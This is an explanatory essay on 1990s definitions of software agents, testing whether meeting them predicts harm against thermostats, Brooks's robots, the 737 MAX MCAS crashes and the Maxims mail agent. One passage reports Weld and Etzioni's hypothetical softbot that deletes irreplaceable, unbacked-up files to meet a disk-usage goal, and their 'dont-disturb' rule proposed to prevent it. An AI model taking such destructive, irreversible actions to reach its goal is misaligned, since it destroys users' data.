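# Harmless systems that meet classic agent criteria and dangerous systems that fail them

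## What the classic definitions of an agent require

In computer science, an agent is roughly a program or machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some independence from the people who made it. The term spread quickly in the early 1990s, and by the middle of the decade researchers had written at least ten competing definitions. The best known come from Stan Franklin and Art Graesser at the University of Memphis, and from Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings in Britain. Some machines that meet their criteria, such as the household thermostat, have hurt almost nobody, while some software that fails them has done serious harm or could do so. We need to know what the criteria require before we can judge whether they predict danger and, if they don't, what would predict it better.

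### Why researchers wanted a dividing line

Part of the reason was advertising. In *What's An Agent, Anyway?*, Foner (1993), of the MIT Media Lab, complained about Magnet, a Macintosh program whose makers billed it as the first intelligent agent for that computer. Magnet found files with certain characteristics and performed some operation on them, so Foner considered it essentially a file-finder. A rival product spoke a greeting when the machine started up and reminded its owner to stop typing every few minutes. Foner wondered why so many companies presented their products as agents "when they are manifestly no such thing".

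In *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) mention a consultancy's forecast that the agent industry would be worth some 3.5 billion US dollars by 2000. They feared that "agent" would become a "noise" term that people could apply to anything. In *Software Agents*, Jennings and Wooldridge (1996) warned that people were hyping agents "to a dangerously high level". They worried mostly about disappointment, since agents would not magically solve old problems such as planning in an uncertain environment.

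When Franklin and Graesser told friends and colleagues that they worked on autonomous agents, the usual reply was that agents sounded just like computer programs. They wrote *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) to explain the difference. Nwana (1996), in *What is an agent?*, written at BT Labs, saw no chance of a consensus definition, partly because the word was already used outside the field, as in travel agents and estate agents, and partly because researchers applied it to such varied work. Nwana cites another author who counted fax redial as a simple agent.

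### The five tests in the Franklin–Graesser definition

Franklin and Graesser looked for what is common to the things most people would agree can act: humans, most other animals, some mobile robots, programs that operate in networks and file systems, and the simulated creatures of artificial-life research. In everyday use, "agent" can mean someone who acts or someone who acts for another person with permission. Since the second also has to act, Franklin and Graesser defined only the first. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and so affects what it will sense later. A system must meet all five of these conditions to be an agent.

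The first test is whether the system senses an environment that it is part of. Whether a system passes depends on its circumstances. A robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent when someone puts it in a place without light. The environment need not be physical. *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* (Franklin, 1997) gives the example of Sumpy, a maintenance program whose entire environment was a UNIX file system. Sumpy sensed it by issuing the commands that report the current directory and its contents.

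The system must also act on that environment. Sumpy wandered between directories, compressing some files and backing up others. But not every change counts as an action. Franklin points out that when a hammer changes the state of a nail, the carpenter acts and the hammer is the instrument. Franklin treats payroll software the same way, because the user does the acting. In the 1996 essay, Franklin and Graesser also remark that an agent needs nobody else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output, but they left this out of the formal definition. The omission matters a good deal for software whose output does nothing until a person reads and follows it.

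The classic definitions also require an agent to keep running, a property known in the literature of the period as temporal continuity. A program that computes an answer and then sits idle until the next call fails this test, even if its answer has large consequences.

An agent can have an agenda without having desires. Franklin explains that every agent needs a source of motivation for its actions, called a drive, which evolution or a designer may supply. A drive can be just a causal mechanism fixed in the hardware or the code. Sumpy had four drives of this kind. Another program from Franklin's group, a clerical assistant that sent out seminar announcements, was designed to store its drives explicitly, but the definition does not require this.

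Finally, the system's actions must be able to change what it senses later, so that sensing and acting form a loop. Most of the systems that the definition excludes fail this test or the one about time. Franklin and Graesser thought that most ordinary programs would fail at least one of the two, however broadly the environment was defined.

"Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" concedes that its definition, which includes bacteria, covers too large a class to be useful as it stands. It proposes narrowing the class by adding properties such as learning, mobility between machines, or a believable personality, each of which would define a subclass. Its taxonomy lists computer viruses as one class of software agent, alongside entertainment programs and programs for specific tasks. The taxonomy has no category for how much damage an agent does.

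### The weak notion and the strong notion

Wooldridge and Jennings started from how researchers were already using the word "agent" and found a general usage, which they called weak and thought relatively uncontentious. In this weak sense, an agent is a computer system with four properties. Autonomy means that it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. Social ability means that it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language. Reactivity means that it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes there. Pro-activeness means that it takes the initiative towards a goal instead of only responding to events.

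The weak notion only partly overlaps with the five tests. Franklin and Graesser do not require an agent to communicate. The weak notion does not explicitly require that a system's actions affect what it later senses, and it brings in persistence only by comparison with a continuously running UNIX process. The largest gap is between having an agenda, which a fixed mechanism can do, and being pro-active, which suggests acting without a prompt. Franklin and Graesser nevertheless treated "goal-oriented" and "pro-active" as names for the same property and held that all their agents had it, which is awkward because their definition counts thermostats as agents.

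The wording of the weak notion soon changed slightly. In a 1996 article, Jennings and Wooldridge required only that agents do most of their problem-solving without direct intervention, which makes autonomy a matter of degree. The same article describes "gopher" agents, which follow rules set in advance. One example is an alert that goes off when a share price moves 10 per cent from its mean. The article credits gopher agents with all four properties, including initiative, although a share-price alert shows little of it. Strict and lenient readers of the criteria can therefore both find support in Jennings and Wooldridge's own work.

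Wooldridge and Jennings report that, under the strong notion, some researchers require an agent to have the four properties and also be a system that people either describe or build in terms of mental concepts such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. The descriptive condition is easy to meet. In an example the survey takes from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, one can coherently treat a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want current. This description isn't useful, because everyone already has a simpler account of how a switch works. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve mental descriptions for systems whose simplest consistent description requires them. Under that rule, whether a mental description is warranted depends partly on how much the observer knows about the mechanism.

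Checking the other option, that a system is built out of beliefs and intentions, requires looking inside it. In *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering*, Lind (2001) says an observer can apply the weak notion to a black box by watching what it does, but reads the strong notion as requiring explicit beliefs, desires and intentions somewhere in the program. Lind thought both notions were too strict.

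### How far the definitions differed

Pattie Maes, an early agent researcher at MIT, set a stricter requirement for the environment. In her definition, as quoted by Franklin and Graesser, agents inhabit a "complex dynamic environment" and act autonomously in it to achieve the goals or tasks they were designed for. Requiring a complex environment would by itself exclude many of the simple devices that the Memphis definition includes.

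The field's leading textbook gives the most permissive definition. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) count as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that this excludes nothing, because every program qualifies if the environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output. But Russell and Norvig weren't trying to exclude anything. They called the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" that splits the world in two. Their example is a clock, which can be seen as a lifeless object or as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing and still does the right thing nearly all the time. A later edition of the chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, keeps the remark but replaces the clock with a pocket calculator, and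 adds that treating a calculator as an agent would hardly help anyone understand it.

Two definitions of an agent may use the same word with different meanings. Russell and Norvig say that a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour, and they note that this is stronger than the common sense of "not under the immediate control of a human". A chess program that looks up every move in a giant table can play without human intervention, so Wooldridge and Jennings would have reason to call it autonomous. Russell and Norvig say such a system has no autonomy at all, because its designer settled every move beforehand. Nwana, at BT Labs, listed autonomy, learning and cooperation. This list leaves out most expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules to a case) because they typically neither learn nor cooperate. Nwana disclaimed the idea that the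 three were necessary or sufficient even for being an agent.

These authors defined agents to classify software or to choose a useful way of looking at it, not to measure danger. None of them proposed comparing the criteria with a record of harm, so a poor match would not count against Franklin and Graesser or the others.

### Harm as a question of its own

Researchers in the 1990s worried about the damage agents might do, but they treated it as a separate problem. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine a software robot whose user tells it to bring disk usage below 90 per cent. It does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape. They proposed giving the planning program rules about which facts in the world it must not change.

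The main rule is called *dont-disturb*. Write W₀ for the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ for its state after the agent's j-th action, and let C be a condition worth protecting, such as "file f is on tape, or f still exists". A sequence of n actions respects the rule if, at every step j from 1 to n and for every file f,

if C is true of f in W₀, then C is true of f in Wⱼ.

Deleting a file that has no backup makes C false, so the planner must either archive the file first or look for another plan. If no safe plan exists, it should refuse the order. A milder rule, *restore*, applies the check only once the plan is finished, and the planner ignores it when it conflicts with the user's request. Weld and Etzioni wrote these rules for agents, but the condition concerns files and tapes and doesn't mention autonomy or initiative. A script that ran once, deleted a file with no backup and stopped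 would also violate it.

Current policy work defines harm in the same way, by outcome. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, call an event an AI incident when the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm, whether directly or indirectly. The harm may be:

- injury to people's health, including mental health
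- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights or of certain legal protections
- damage to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss to organisations counted as damage to property

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and near misses count as hazards. Harm is damage that has already occurred, while a hazard is a capacity to cause it. The same distinction applies to machines that nobody would call AI. A system that has never caused harm may still be a serious hazard, perhaps because harm has been avoided by luck or because its owners have tightly restricted it.

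Perset and Aranda's definitions contain no test of agency. Agentic systems appear only in a clarifying note that incidents can arise from interactions between two or more AI systems, including agentic ones.

Systems can cause damage by accident, through misuse or through interaction. In an accident, nobody intends the damage. The system either breaks down or does exactly what its instructions require and wrecks something nobody thought to protect, as in the story of the deleted files. In misuse, a person uses the system to do harm. (Perset and Aranda also speak of unintentional misuse, which is closer to accident.) In harm from interaction, several systems together cause damage, though each may work as its makers intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines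 AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* outlines as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks correspond only loosely to harm from interaction, because they cover broad social effects of widespread deployment, which can occur without any two systems affecting each other.

What we should expect of the agent criteria depends on how the harm comes about. In misuse, a person supplies the goal and the initiative, so a tool with no agenda, such as Franklin's hammer, can play a part in something terrible.

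### What a counterexample can prove

The claim that every agent is dangerous is easy to confuse with the claim that only agents are dangerous. The first treats meeting the criteria as sufficient for danger, so a single harmless agent refutes it. The second treats meeting them as necessary, so only a dangerous system that is not an agent can refute it, and such a system does not refute the first claim.

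In this argument, a system counts as harmless only if it has done little damage and also poses little hazard, since a system that has done little damage may simply not have gone wrong yet. A non-agent can count as dangerous either because it has already done harm or because there is good evidence that it is hazardous, though past harm is the stronger basis.

Refuting both claims would not show that meeting the criteria is uncorrelated with being dangerous. In a hypothetical group of 100 agents and 100 non-agents, suppose 30 of the agents and 5 of the non-agents are dangerous. The 70 harmless agents and 5 dangerous non-agents are counterexamples to the claims, but an agent is still six times as likely to be dangerous as a non-agent.

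### Scoring a system

Judging whether a system meets the criteria requires checking each one separately, so the table divides the Franklin–Graesser definition and the weak notion of agency into nine items.

| Item | Definition | What earns a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Senses its environment | Franklin–Graesser | It takes in some part of the state of surroundings to which it belongs |
| Acts on it | Franklin–Graesser | It changes those surroundings itself |
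| Over time | Franklin–Graesser | It keeps running instead of running once and stopping |
| Own agenda | Franklin–Graesser | A built-in drive or goal steers what it does |
| Affects later sensing | Franklin–Graesser | Its actions alter what it can take in afterwards |
| Autonomy | Weak notion | It works without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state |
| Social ability | Weak notion | It interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some communication language |
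| Reactivity | Weak notion | It perceives changes and responds in time |
| Pro-activeness | Weak notion | It takes the initiative towards a goal |

A system gets a pass, a fail or a "disputed" on each item. "Disputed" means that a fair reader could decide either way, usually because the wording is loose or because the answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Each definition requires all its items, so a system with one clear fail is not an agent under that definition, and a system with no fails but at least one disputed item has a disputed claim to be one. The strong notion gets no mark because it depends more on how people build or describe a system than on what the system does.

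Franklin and Graesser say that a spell checker that runs on request is typically not an agent, because it does its job and stops, and its output does not normally affect what it senses later. They allow that a checker that watches the typing and corrects on the fly might well be one. This second checker continuously reads and changes the document, has correct spelling as its built-in goal, and goes on to read text it has altered, so it passes all five of their tests. Under Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency, it is reactive and, if it doesn't ask permission, autonomous. Whether it is proactive is disputed, because every correction responds to a mistake that somebody has just typed. It seems to lack social ability unless a changed word on the screen counts as a message in a communication language. The same program is therefore an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition,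 probably not one under Wooldridge and Jennings's, and one under Russell and Norvig's whenever it helps to think of it that way.

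## Thermostats and reactive robots

In the 1990s people were used to hearing software called an agent, so the household thermostat is a stranger candidate than a spell checker. It is a feedback controller, a device that measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. It is also about the simplest machine that anyone in this literature seriously counted as an agent.

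### A thermostat, step by step

Suppose the target is 20°C. A thermostat that turned the heater on just below 20 and off just above it would click back and forth all evening, so a practical one leaves a gap:

- below 19.5°C, turn the heater on
- above 20.5°C, turn the heater off
- anywhere in between, leave the heater as it is

Start with the room at 21°C and the heater off. As the room cools through 20°C nothing happens, and at 19.4°C the heater comes on. The room then warms back through 20°C with the heater still running, until at 20.6°C the heater goes off and the cycle starts again. A reading of 20°C therefore goes with a heater that is off on the way down and on on the way up. To produce this difference the thermostat needs one bit of memory, which the position of its switch supplies. Write T for the temperature, h for the heater's present state (1 for on, 0 for off) and h′ for its next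 state. The whole program is then

h′ = 1 if T < 19.5; h′ = 0 if T > 20.5; otherwise h′ = h.

Franklin and Graesser expected readers to object to calling a thermostat an agent, but they did so anyway. They place humans among the most complex agents and the thermostat among the simplest, because it senses very little, can do only one thing and has an "absurdly simple control structure". It still meets their five tests. The thermostat is part of the room whose temperature it reads. It changes the room by running the heater, and it keeps doing so all winter. Its agenda is the target temperature on the dial, which is enough because their definition accepts drives without desires. The heat raises its next reading, so its actions affect what it senses later.

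Textbook writers have mostly accepted that a thermostat is an agent. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of an online AI textbook, counts it as an agent with embedded preferences, such as keeping the room pleasant, although it arguably doesn't know that it has them. In teaching slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) list it under "Simple (Uninteresting) Agents", with a goal that somebody has delegated to it. The same slides show a spectrum of autonomy from people to simple machines, which are labelled as having no autonomy. A thermostat presumably belongs with the simple machines.

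### Where the weak notion disagrees

A thermostat meets the reactivity criterion in Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency. It also meets the autonomy criterion if we count its one bit of internal state as enough. It less clearly meets the other two, social ability and pro-activeness.

Pro-activeness is the more interesting problem, because Franklin and Graesser claim it for all their agents. In their table of agent properties, they list it as "goal-oriented" and explain that such a system "does not simply act in response to the environment". Yet a few paragraphs later they describe another researcher's category of "regulation agent", which they think probably got its name from the thermostat. A regulation agent reacts to each input as it arrives, always has a response ready, and neither plans nor learns, so it seems very much to act simply in response to its environment.

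A thermostat's memory does not make it more than reactive. What the heater does depends on the remembered bit as well as the current temperature, but earlier temperatures set that bit, so the thermostat is still only responding, with a slight delay. The thermostat has a better claim to be an agent if "goal-oriented" means having a target and acting to reach it. Wooldridge allows something close to this in a later textbook chapter, written without Jennings, where he treats any ordinary procedure in a programming language as goal-directed in the sense that its author meant it to bring about a certain result. On this reading, however, nearly every program passes. Wooldridge thought the hard part was building a system that pursues its goals systematically and also notices when a goal or a plan has stopped making sense. A thermostat does not notice this, and will keep heating a house with the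 front door open until the fuel runs out.

Social ability is easier to score than pro-activeness. Wooldridge points out that computers exchange data all the time, but social ability involves negotiating and cooperating with others who have goals of their own. A thermostat only sends an on-off signal to a boiler, so it fails this criterion. Its pro-activeness is disputed, but its lack of social ability excludes it from the weak notion of agency.

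Wooldridge seems to have accepted this result and changed the terminology to fit it. In the later chapter, an agent only has to be situated in an environment and able to act autonomously there to meet its design objectives, and the thermostat is the opening example. Reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability now distinguish *intelligent* agents, which do not include the thermostat.

### Transistors and light switches

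Researchers also discuss systems simpler than thermostats, mostly as warnings. In *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings considered defining an agent as something that acts autonomously and rationally, where acting rationally means maximising performance on some measure of value. They noticed that a transistor, which is essentially an electronic switch, meets this definition. If the measure is "conduct when there is a signal at the control terminal, and otherwise don't", a working transistor scores perfectly without anyone guiding it. They took this as a reason to abandon the definition.

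Franklin and Graesser's tests do better with the transistor. A lone transistor has no obvious agenda, and its output doesn't affect its later input unless an engineer wires the circuit that way. Adding a temperature sensor and a heater to such a circuit makes a thermostat, and whatever agency it has comes from the arrangement of its parts.

The light switch described as a cooperative agent in Wooldridge and Jennings's survey came from Yoav Shoham. In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham (1993) proposed building software out of beliefs, commitments and capabilities, and held that "agenthood is in the mind of the programmer", so anything can count as an agent if someone chooses to analyse it in those terms. This view could allow nonsensical descriptions, and Shoham used the switch as an example, concluding that attributing beliefs to it "does not buy us anything".

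Shoham then said that using a mental word responsibly requires a precise theory of what the word means, a demonstration that the component obeys the theory, and a demonstration that the theory helps in analysing or designing the machine. Without these, Shoham remarked, one could swap the labels "belief" and "commitment", or call one of them "F112", and lose nothing. The light switch fails the last condition, and the thermostat probably does too, since the three-line rule above already predicts everything it will do.

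The light switch example is also relevant to danger, although Shoham wasn't concerned with that. Calling the switch a cooperative agent doesn't affect whether it controls a reading lamp or a circular saw.

One way to exclude all these awkward cases, including transistors and thermostats, would be to require agents to be "high-level", meaning that they use symbolic representations or do something like explicit reasoning. Wooldridge and Jennings rejected this requirement because it would also exclude a family of robots at MIT that had no such representations but could still do things that impressed AI researchers.

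### Control in layers

In the mid-1980s, most builders of mobile robots divided the control program into stages that gathered sensor data, turned it into a model of the world, made a plan and carried it out. The robot could do nothing until every stage existed. Rodney Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) proposed dividing the program by behaviour instead, so that each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete activity of its own. Brooks built reactive robots with this design, which became known as the subsumption architecture.

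The lowest layer only avoids contact with objects. On Allen, the earliest of the robots, this layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object that caused it, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. The layer added up the pushes and, if the total was large enough, moved the robot in the resulting direction. A separate reflex halted the robot if something was right in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached and then scurry off.

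Brooks debugged that layer thoroughly, never changed it again, and put another on top. The new layer picked a random heading every ten seconds or so, added it to the pushes from obstacles, and replaced the lower layer's result with the sum. Allen now wandered without hitting things. Another layer used the sonar to find distant places and head for them.

A higher layer takes control by *suppression*, which replaces the messages on one of the lower layer's wires, or by *inhibition*, which blocks them. Brooks (1990) explains in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that each message from the higher layer takes effect for only two ticks of the robot's clock, and on most of the robots a tick was 0.04 seconds. If the higher layer stops sending messages, it loses control within about 0.08 seconds, and the lower layer, which has been running all along, resumes steering.

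Herbert was the most ambitious robot of this kind. It carried 24 slow processors, 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, and a laser scanner that made a depth image of the space in front of it once a second, out to about 12 feet. Its job was to wander into people's offices and take empty soda cans off their desks. It did this, when it did, as follows:

1. The lower layers moved the robot around the office, following walls and steering clear of obstacles.
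2. When the scanner picked up something shaped like a soda can, another behaviour drove the robot until its arm was in line with the object. It sent no message to the arm.
3. The arm's own behaviours monitored the wheels. Once the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to move.
4. Simple sensors on the hand found the can, and the arm brought the hand to where it had a finger on either side.
5. Anything between the fingers broke an infrared beam, and the hand closed. The arm then pulled back.

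Each of Herbert's behaviours ran whenever its trigger occurred, and no part of the robot stored a plan to fetch a can. If a person put a can in its open hand, the arm would retract exactly as if the robot had found the can itself.

Genghis was a six-legged walker that weighed one kilogram and had 12 motors. Brooks's group again added one ability at a time. The robot could first stand up, and then walk without sensing. Later layers used force measurements to adapt its gait to rough ground and to lift its legs over obstacles. A tilt sensor switched off some of that adaptation when it wasn't appropriate, and whiskers let the robot raise its feet earlier. The last two layers used heat sensors, so that Genghis walked only when a person was present and then followed that person around. It had no central model of where its body or even any single leg was. By Brooks's account, it walked over rough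 terrain.

Herbert's record is worse. Gat, in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, calls the robot very unreliable and says there is no record of it ever retrieving a can without a flaw. Gat worked on a competing architecture, which is a reason for some caution, but Brooks gives no success rate that would contradict the claim. Gat reports that Tooth, a small robot that collected styrofoam cups and took them to a light bulb, ran dozens of trials without failing. Gat acknowledges that Herbert was attempting something much harder, because it found its cans by vision.

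### Scoring the robots

Herbert passes Franklin and Graesser's five tests, as expected, since they used it as one of their model cases. They said that each of Herbert's layers passes too, which makes the robot a society of agents. Genghis as a whole also passes, but its second layer alone fails the first test because it makes the legs walk without any sensing.

Under the weak notion, both robots are autonomous and reactive. Herbert also passes as pro-active, with a better claim than a thermostat, because it went looking for cans that nobody had pointed out to it. Brooks stresses that the robots' apparently goal-directed behaviour came from simpler behaviours that had no such goal, but the weak notion is based on what a system does. Genghis is rated "disputed" on pro-activeness because it stood still until a warm body came near. Neither robot communicated in anything like a language, and Herbert's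 behaviours did not even send messages to one another.

### What kept them harmless

Neither Brooks nor Gat mentions these machines hurting anyone. Herbert's incompetence can't be the whole reason, because Tooth did its job reliably.

These robots were harmless largely because of their physical limits. In 1990 Brooks was building a stronger successor to Genghis that would weigh 1.6 kilograms and move at about three kilometres an hour. At that speed its kinetic energy would be about half a joule, as much as it would gain by falling three and a half centimetres. It would walk for about 30 minutes on its batteries and then need four and a half hours in the sun to recharge. Herbert's hand was designed to pick up empty cans, though it would close on anything that broke the beam, including a person's thumb.

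Gat notes that a reactive robot with sonar sometimes bumps into an obstacle because the sound bounces off it at an angle, as light does off a mirror, and no echo returns. The robot keeps almost no memory, so it acts directly on the false reading instead of inferring that the wall it detected a moment ago is probably still there.

People could also step in. Gat jokes about "running researcher syndrome", in which the researcher has to chase a robot to press its emergency stop button. Gat is mocking older robots that followed plans, but the button is just as useful on a reactive one. A robot that stays in one building and can be caught on foot can do only limited damage before somebody stops it.

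A thermostat has similar limits. It measures one quantity and switches one device, so it can make only one kind of mistake. If its sensor sticks at 15°C, the heater stays on permanently, and the room warms until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. With a 5,000-watt heater and a home that loses 200 watts for each degree it is warmer than outdoors, the temperature levels off 25 degrees above the outside air, or at 30°C on a 5°C day. This could be dangerous for a baby or a frail person, but the heat takes a while to build up, and anyone at home can open a window or turn the heater off.

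### The same loop in an aircraft

After the thermostat, Wooldridge's chapter mentions some grander control systems of the same general kind, including nuclear reactor controls and fly-by-wire aircraft, and credits them with much richer decision structures. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function whose core was not much richer than a thermostat's. This was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. According to Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing designed it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was pointing too high. It took its input from a sensor for the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and it acted by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that sets the aircraft's pitch. Leaving out the conditions under which it was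 active, the rule was

angle of attack too high → move the stabiliser to bring the nose down.

With a working sensor this is an ordinary feedback loop. The nose comes down, the measured angle falls, and the function stops.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's transport accident investigators, traces the loss of control to that sensor, the only source of data for MCAS. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy*, citing the preliminary findings, reported that flight data showed the pilots struggling while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* from the ATSB, the Australian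 safety bureau that assisted the inquiry.

Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that all 157 people on board died, which brings the total for the two crashes to 346. The Ethiopian investigators found that faulty data from an angle-of-attack sensor had again caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots lost control while also dealing with several warnings, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023).

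The investigators disagreed about much else. The Ethiopian team named the activation of MCAS as the probable cause and blamed the bad data on electrical faults. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, found that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and torn off its vane. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's comment that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures that existed at the time. But both sides accepted that the sensor output was wrong and that the aircraft received nose-down inputs that no pilot had commanded.

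Like the thermostat stuck at 15°C, the controller in the MAX followed its rule correctly on a false reading, and it kept going because its actions no longer removed the condition that triggered them. The thermostat's error ends in a stuffy room, but the error in the MAX had no harmless point at which to level off.

The broken sensor also complicates the scoring on whether the system's actions affect what it senses later. If the NTSB is right about the vane, bringing the nose down on Flight 302, which killed 157 people, could not properly change that sensor's reading. MCAS would then clearly be an agent on a normal flight, but its status on Flight 302 would be doubtful.

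| Item | Thermostat | Herbert | Genghis | MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses its environment | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Acts on it | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Over time | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Own agenda | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Affects later sensing | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass; disputed with a broken sensor |
| Autonomy | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Social ability | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
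| Reactivity | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Pro-activeness | Disputed | Pass | Disputed | Disputed |

When its sensor works, MCAS gets the same marks as the thermostat on all nine items, so a difference in agency, as these definitions measure it, cannot explain the difference in deaths. Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans, is the only system in the table that scores higher. None of the four systems is an agent under the weak notion, so for readers who require social ability, MCAS is also a counterexample to the claim that only agents are dangerous. The three harmless machines are counterexamples to the claim that every agent is dangerous, but only under Franklin and Graesser's definition.

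### What the comparison leaves open

The two controllers differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered most. An aircraft carries many people at high speed, close to the ground during take-off, and there may be only minutes to correct a wrong action.

Another difference is that people who live with a thermostat know it is there. KNKT described MCAS as undisclosed, and Aviation Week reports that it was largely unknown before the Lion Air crash. After the crash, operators received instructions for countering it, though regulators did not require formal training. If the NTSB is right that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered, the MAX had something like an off switch, but the pilots had to work out that they needed it while other warnings were going off.

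MCAS was only one of the things that failed. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that each made the accident more likely or more severe. One was the decision to rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Maintenance was also at fault. The aircraft had shown similar problems on its previous flight, but the crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault before the next take-off.

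Measuring only one thing limits the mistakes a thermostat can make, which helps explain why it is harmless, but it also leaves the thermostat unable to detect a false reading. Hardly anyone considers the single sensor in a typical household thermostat a design flaw. In the MAX, relying on a single sensor was a serious flaw because much more depended on the reading.

MCAS is also an unrepresentative example, known outside aviation because it crashed two aircraft. Other automatic functions move the control surfaces of airliners on thousands of flights every day and hurt nobody, so controlling part of an aircraft is not enough to make a feedback loop deadly.

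## Mail-filtering agents, shopping agents and computer worms

The software assistants that researchers built in the 1990s could communicate, unlike thermostats, Herbert and MCAS. They sorted mail or compared prices for a person, reported what they found, and in some cases consulted one another. This makes them much closer than a thermostat to what the field usually meant by an agent.

### A mail agent that learned by watching

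Maxims came from Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Lab. According to the 1995 MIT News article *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, it worked with Eudora, a mail program for Macintoshes and PCs, and could decide which messages to archive, forward or delete. Maes and Kozierok had explained the method in 1993 in *Learning Interface Agents*, using the program's earlier name, the mail clerk.

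Mail-sorting programs already existed, but their users had to write and update the rules. Maes and Kozierok wanted an agent that started with almost no knowledge and learned its user's habits. Whenever the user acted on a message, the agent stored the action with a description of the message, including the sender, the recipients, the keywords in the subject line and whether the user had replied. When new mail arrived, the agent looked up the most similar past cases, perhaps the nearest five.

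The mail agent measured similarity as a distance, adding up the differences between two messages feature by feature. It gave more weight to features that had predicted the user's actions well. If the user always put mail from a certain sender in the same folder, for example, the sender's name got a lot of weight. Two different senders counted as close if the user had tended to treat their mail alike.

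Each of the nearest cases then voted for the action that the user had taken in it, with a vote of 1/d for a case at distance d. The action with the highest total became the agent's prediction. The agent also worked out how confident it was:

confidence = [1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)] × n/N

- N is the number of nearest cases consulted, and n is how many of them lie within some maximum distance.
- d₁ is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of cases within the maximum distance that have that action.
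- d₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for cases with any other action, except that n₂ is never less than 1.

The part in brackets is large when the cases for the prediction are closer and more numerous than the cases against it. The last part is small when the agent has seen few messages like the new one. If the result is negative, the agent treats it as zero.

The agent's next step depended on two confidence thresholds. If its confidence in an action was above the "tell-me" threshold, it suggested the action, and if it was above the higher "do-it" threshold, it went ahead without asking. Below both, it made no suggestion. The user set the thresholds separately for each kind of action and could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse.

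### One message, worked through

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a message arrives from a mailing list about robots. The user filed four of the five nearest past messages in a folder called "Robots" and deleted the fifth. The four filed messages are at distances of 0.2, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 from the new one, and the deleted message is at 0.8. All five count because the maximum distance is 1.

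Filing gets 5 + 4 + 2.5 + 2 = 13.5 votes and deleting gets 1.25, so the agent predicts filing. Its confidence is

[1 − (0.2/4) ÷ (0.8/1)] × 5/5 = 1 − 0.0625 ≈ 0.94.

The user has set the tell-me threshold for filing at 0.3 and the do-it threshold at 0.8, so the agent files the message and adds this to a report that the user can read at any time. If the user had instead deleted the four closest messages and filed the fifth, the agent would predict deletion with the same confidence. If the do-it threshold for deletion were 0.98, the agent could only suggest deleting the message.

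The user could look through the report and tell the agent not to repeat an action, and the agent stored the corrected case in its memory. To explain an action, the agent could show the similar messages it had relied on. It could also learn from made-up examples, such as a blank message with only the sender filled in, which the user dragged to the right folder.

By 1995 the group's agents could also learn from one another. MIT News reports that an agent could ask on a bulletin board what other agents would do in its situation, and that over time it learned which of them gave useful answers. Maes said that year, in a remark collected by Elon University, that agents working separately had been learning the same things and that they learned faster once they collaborated.

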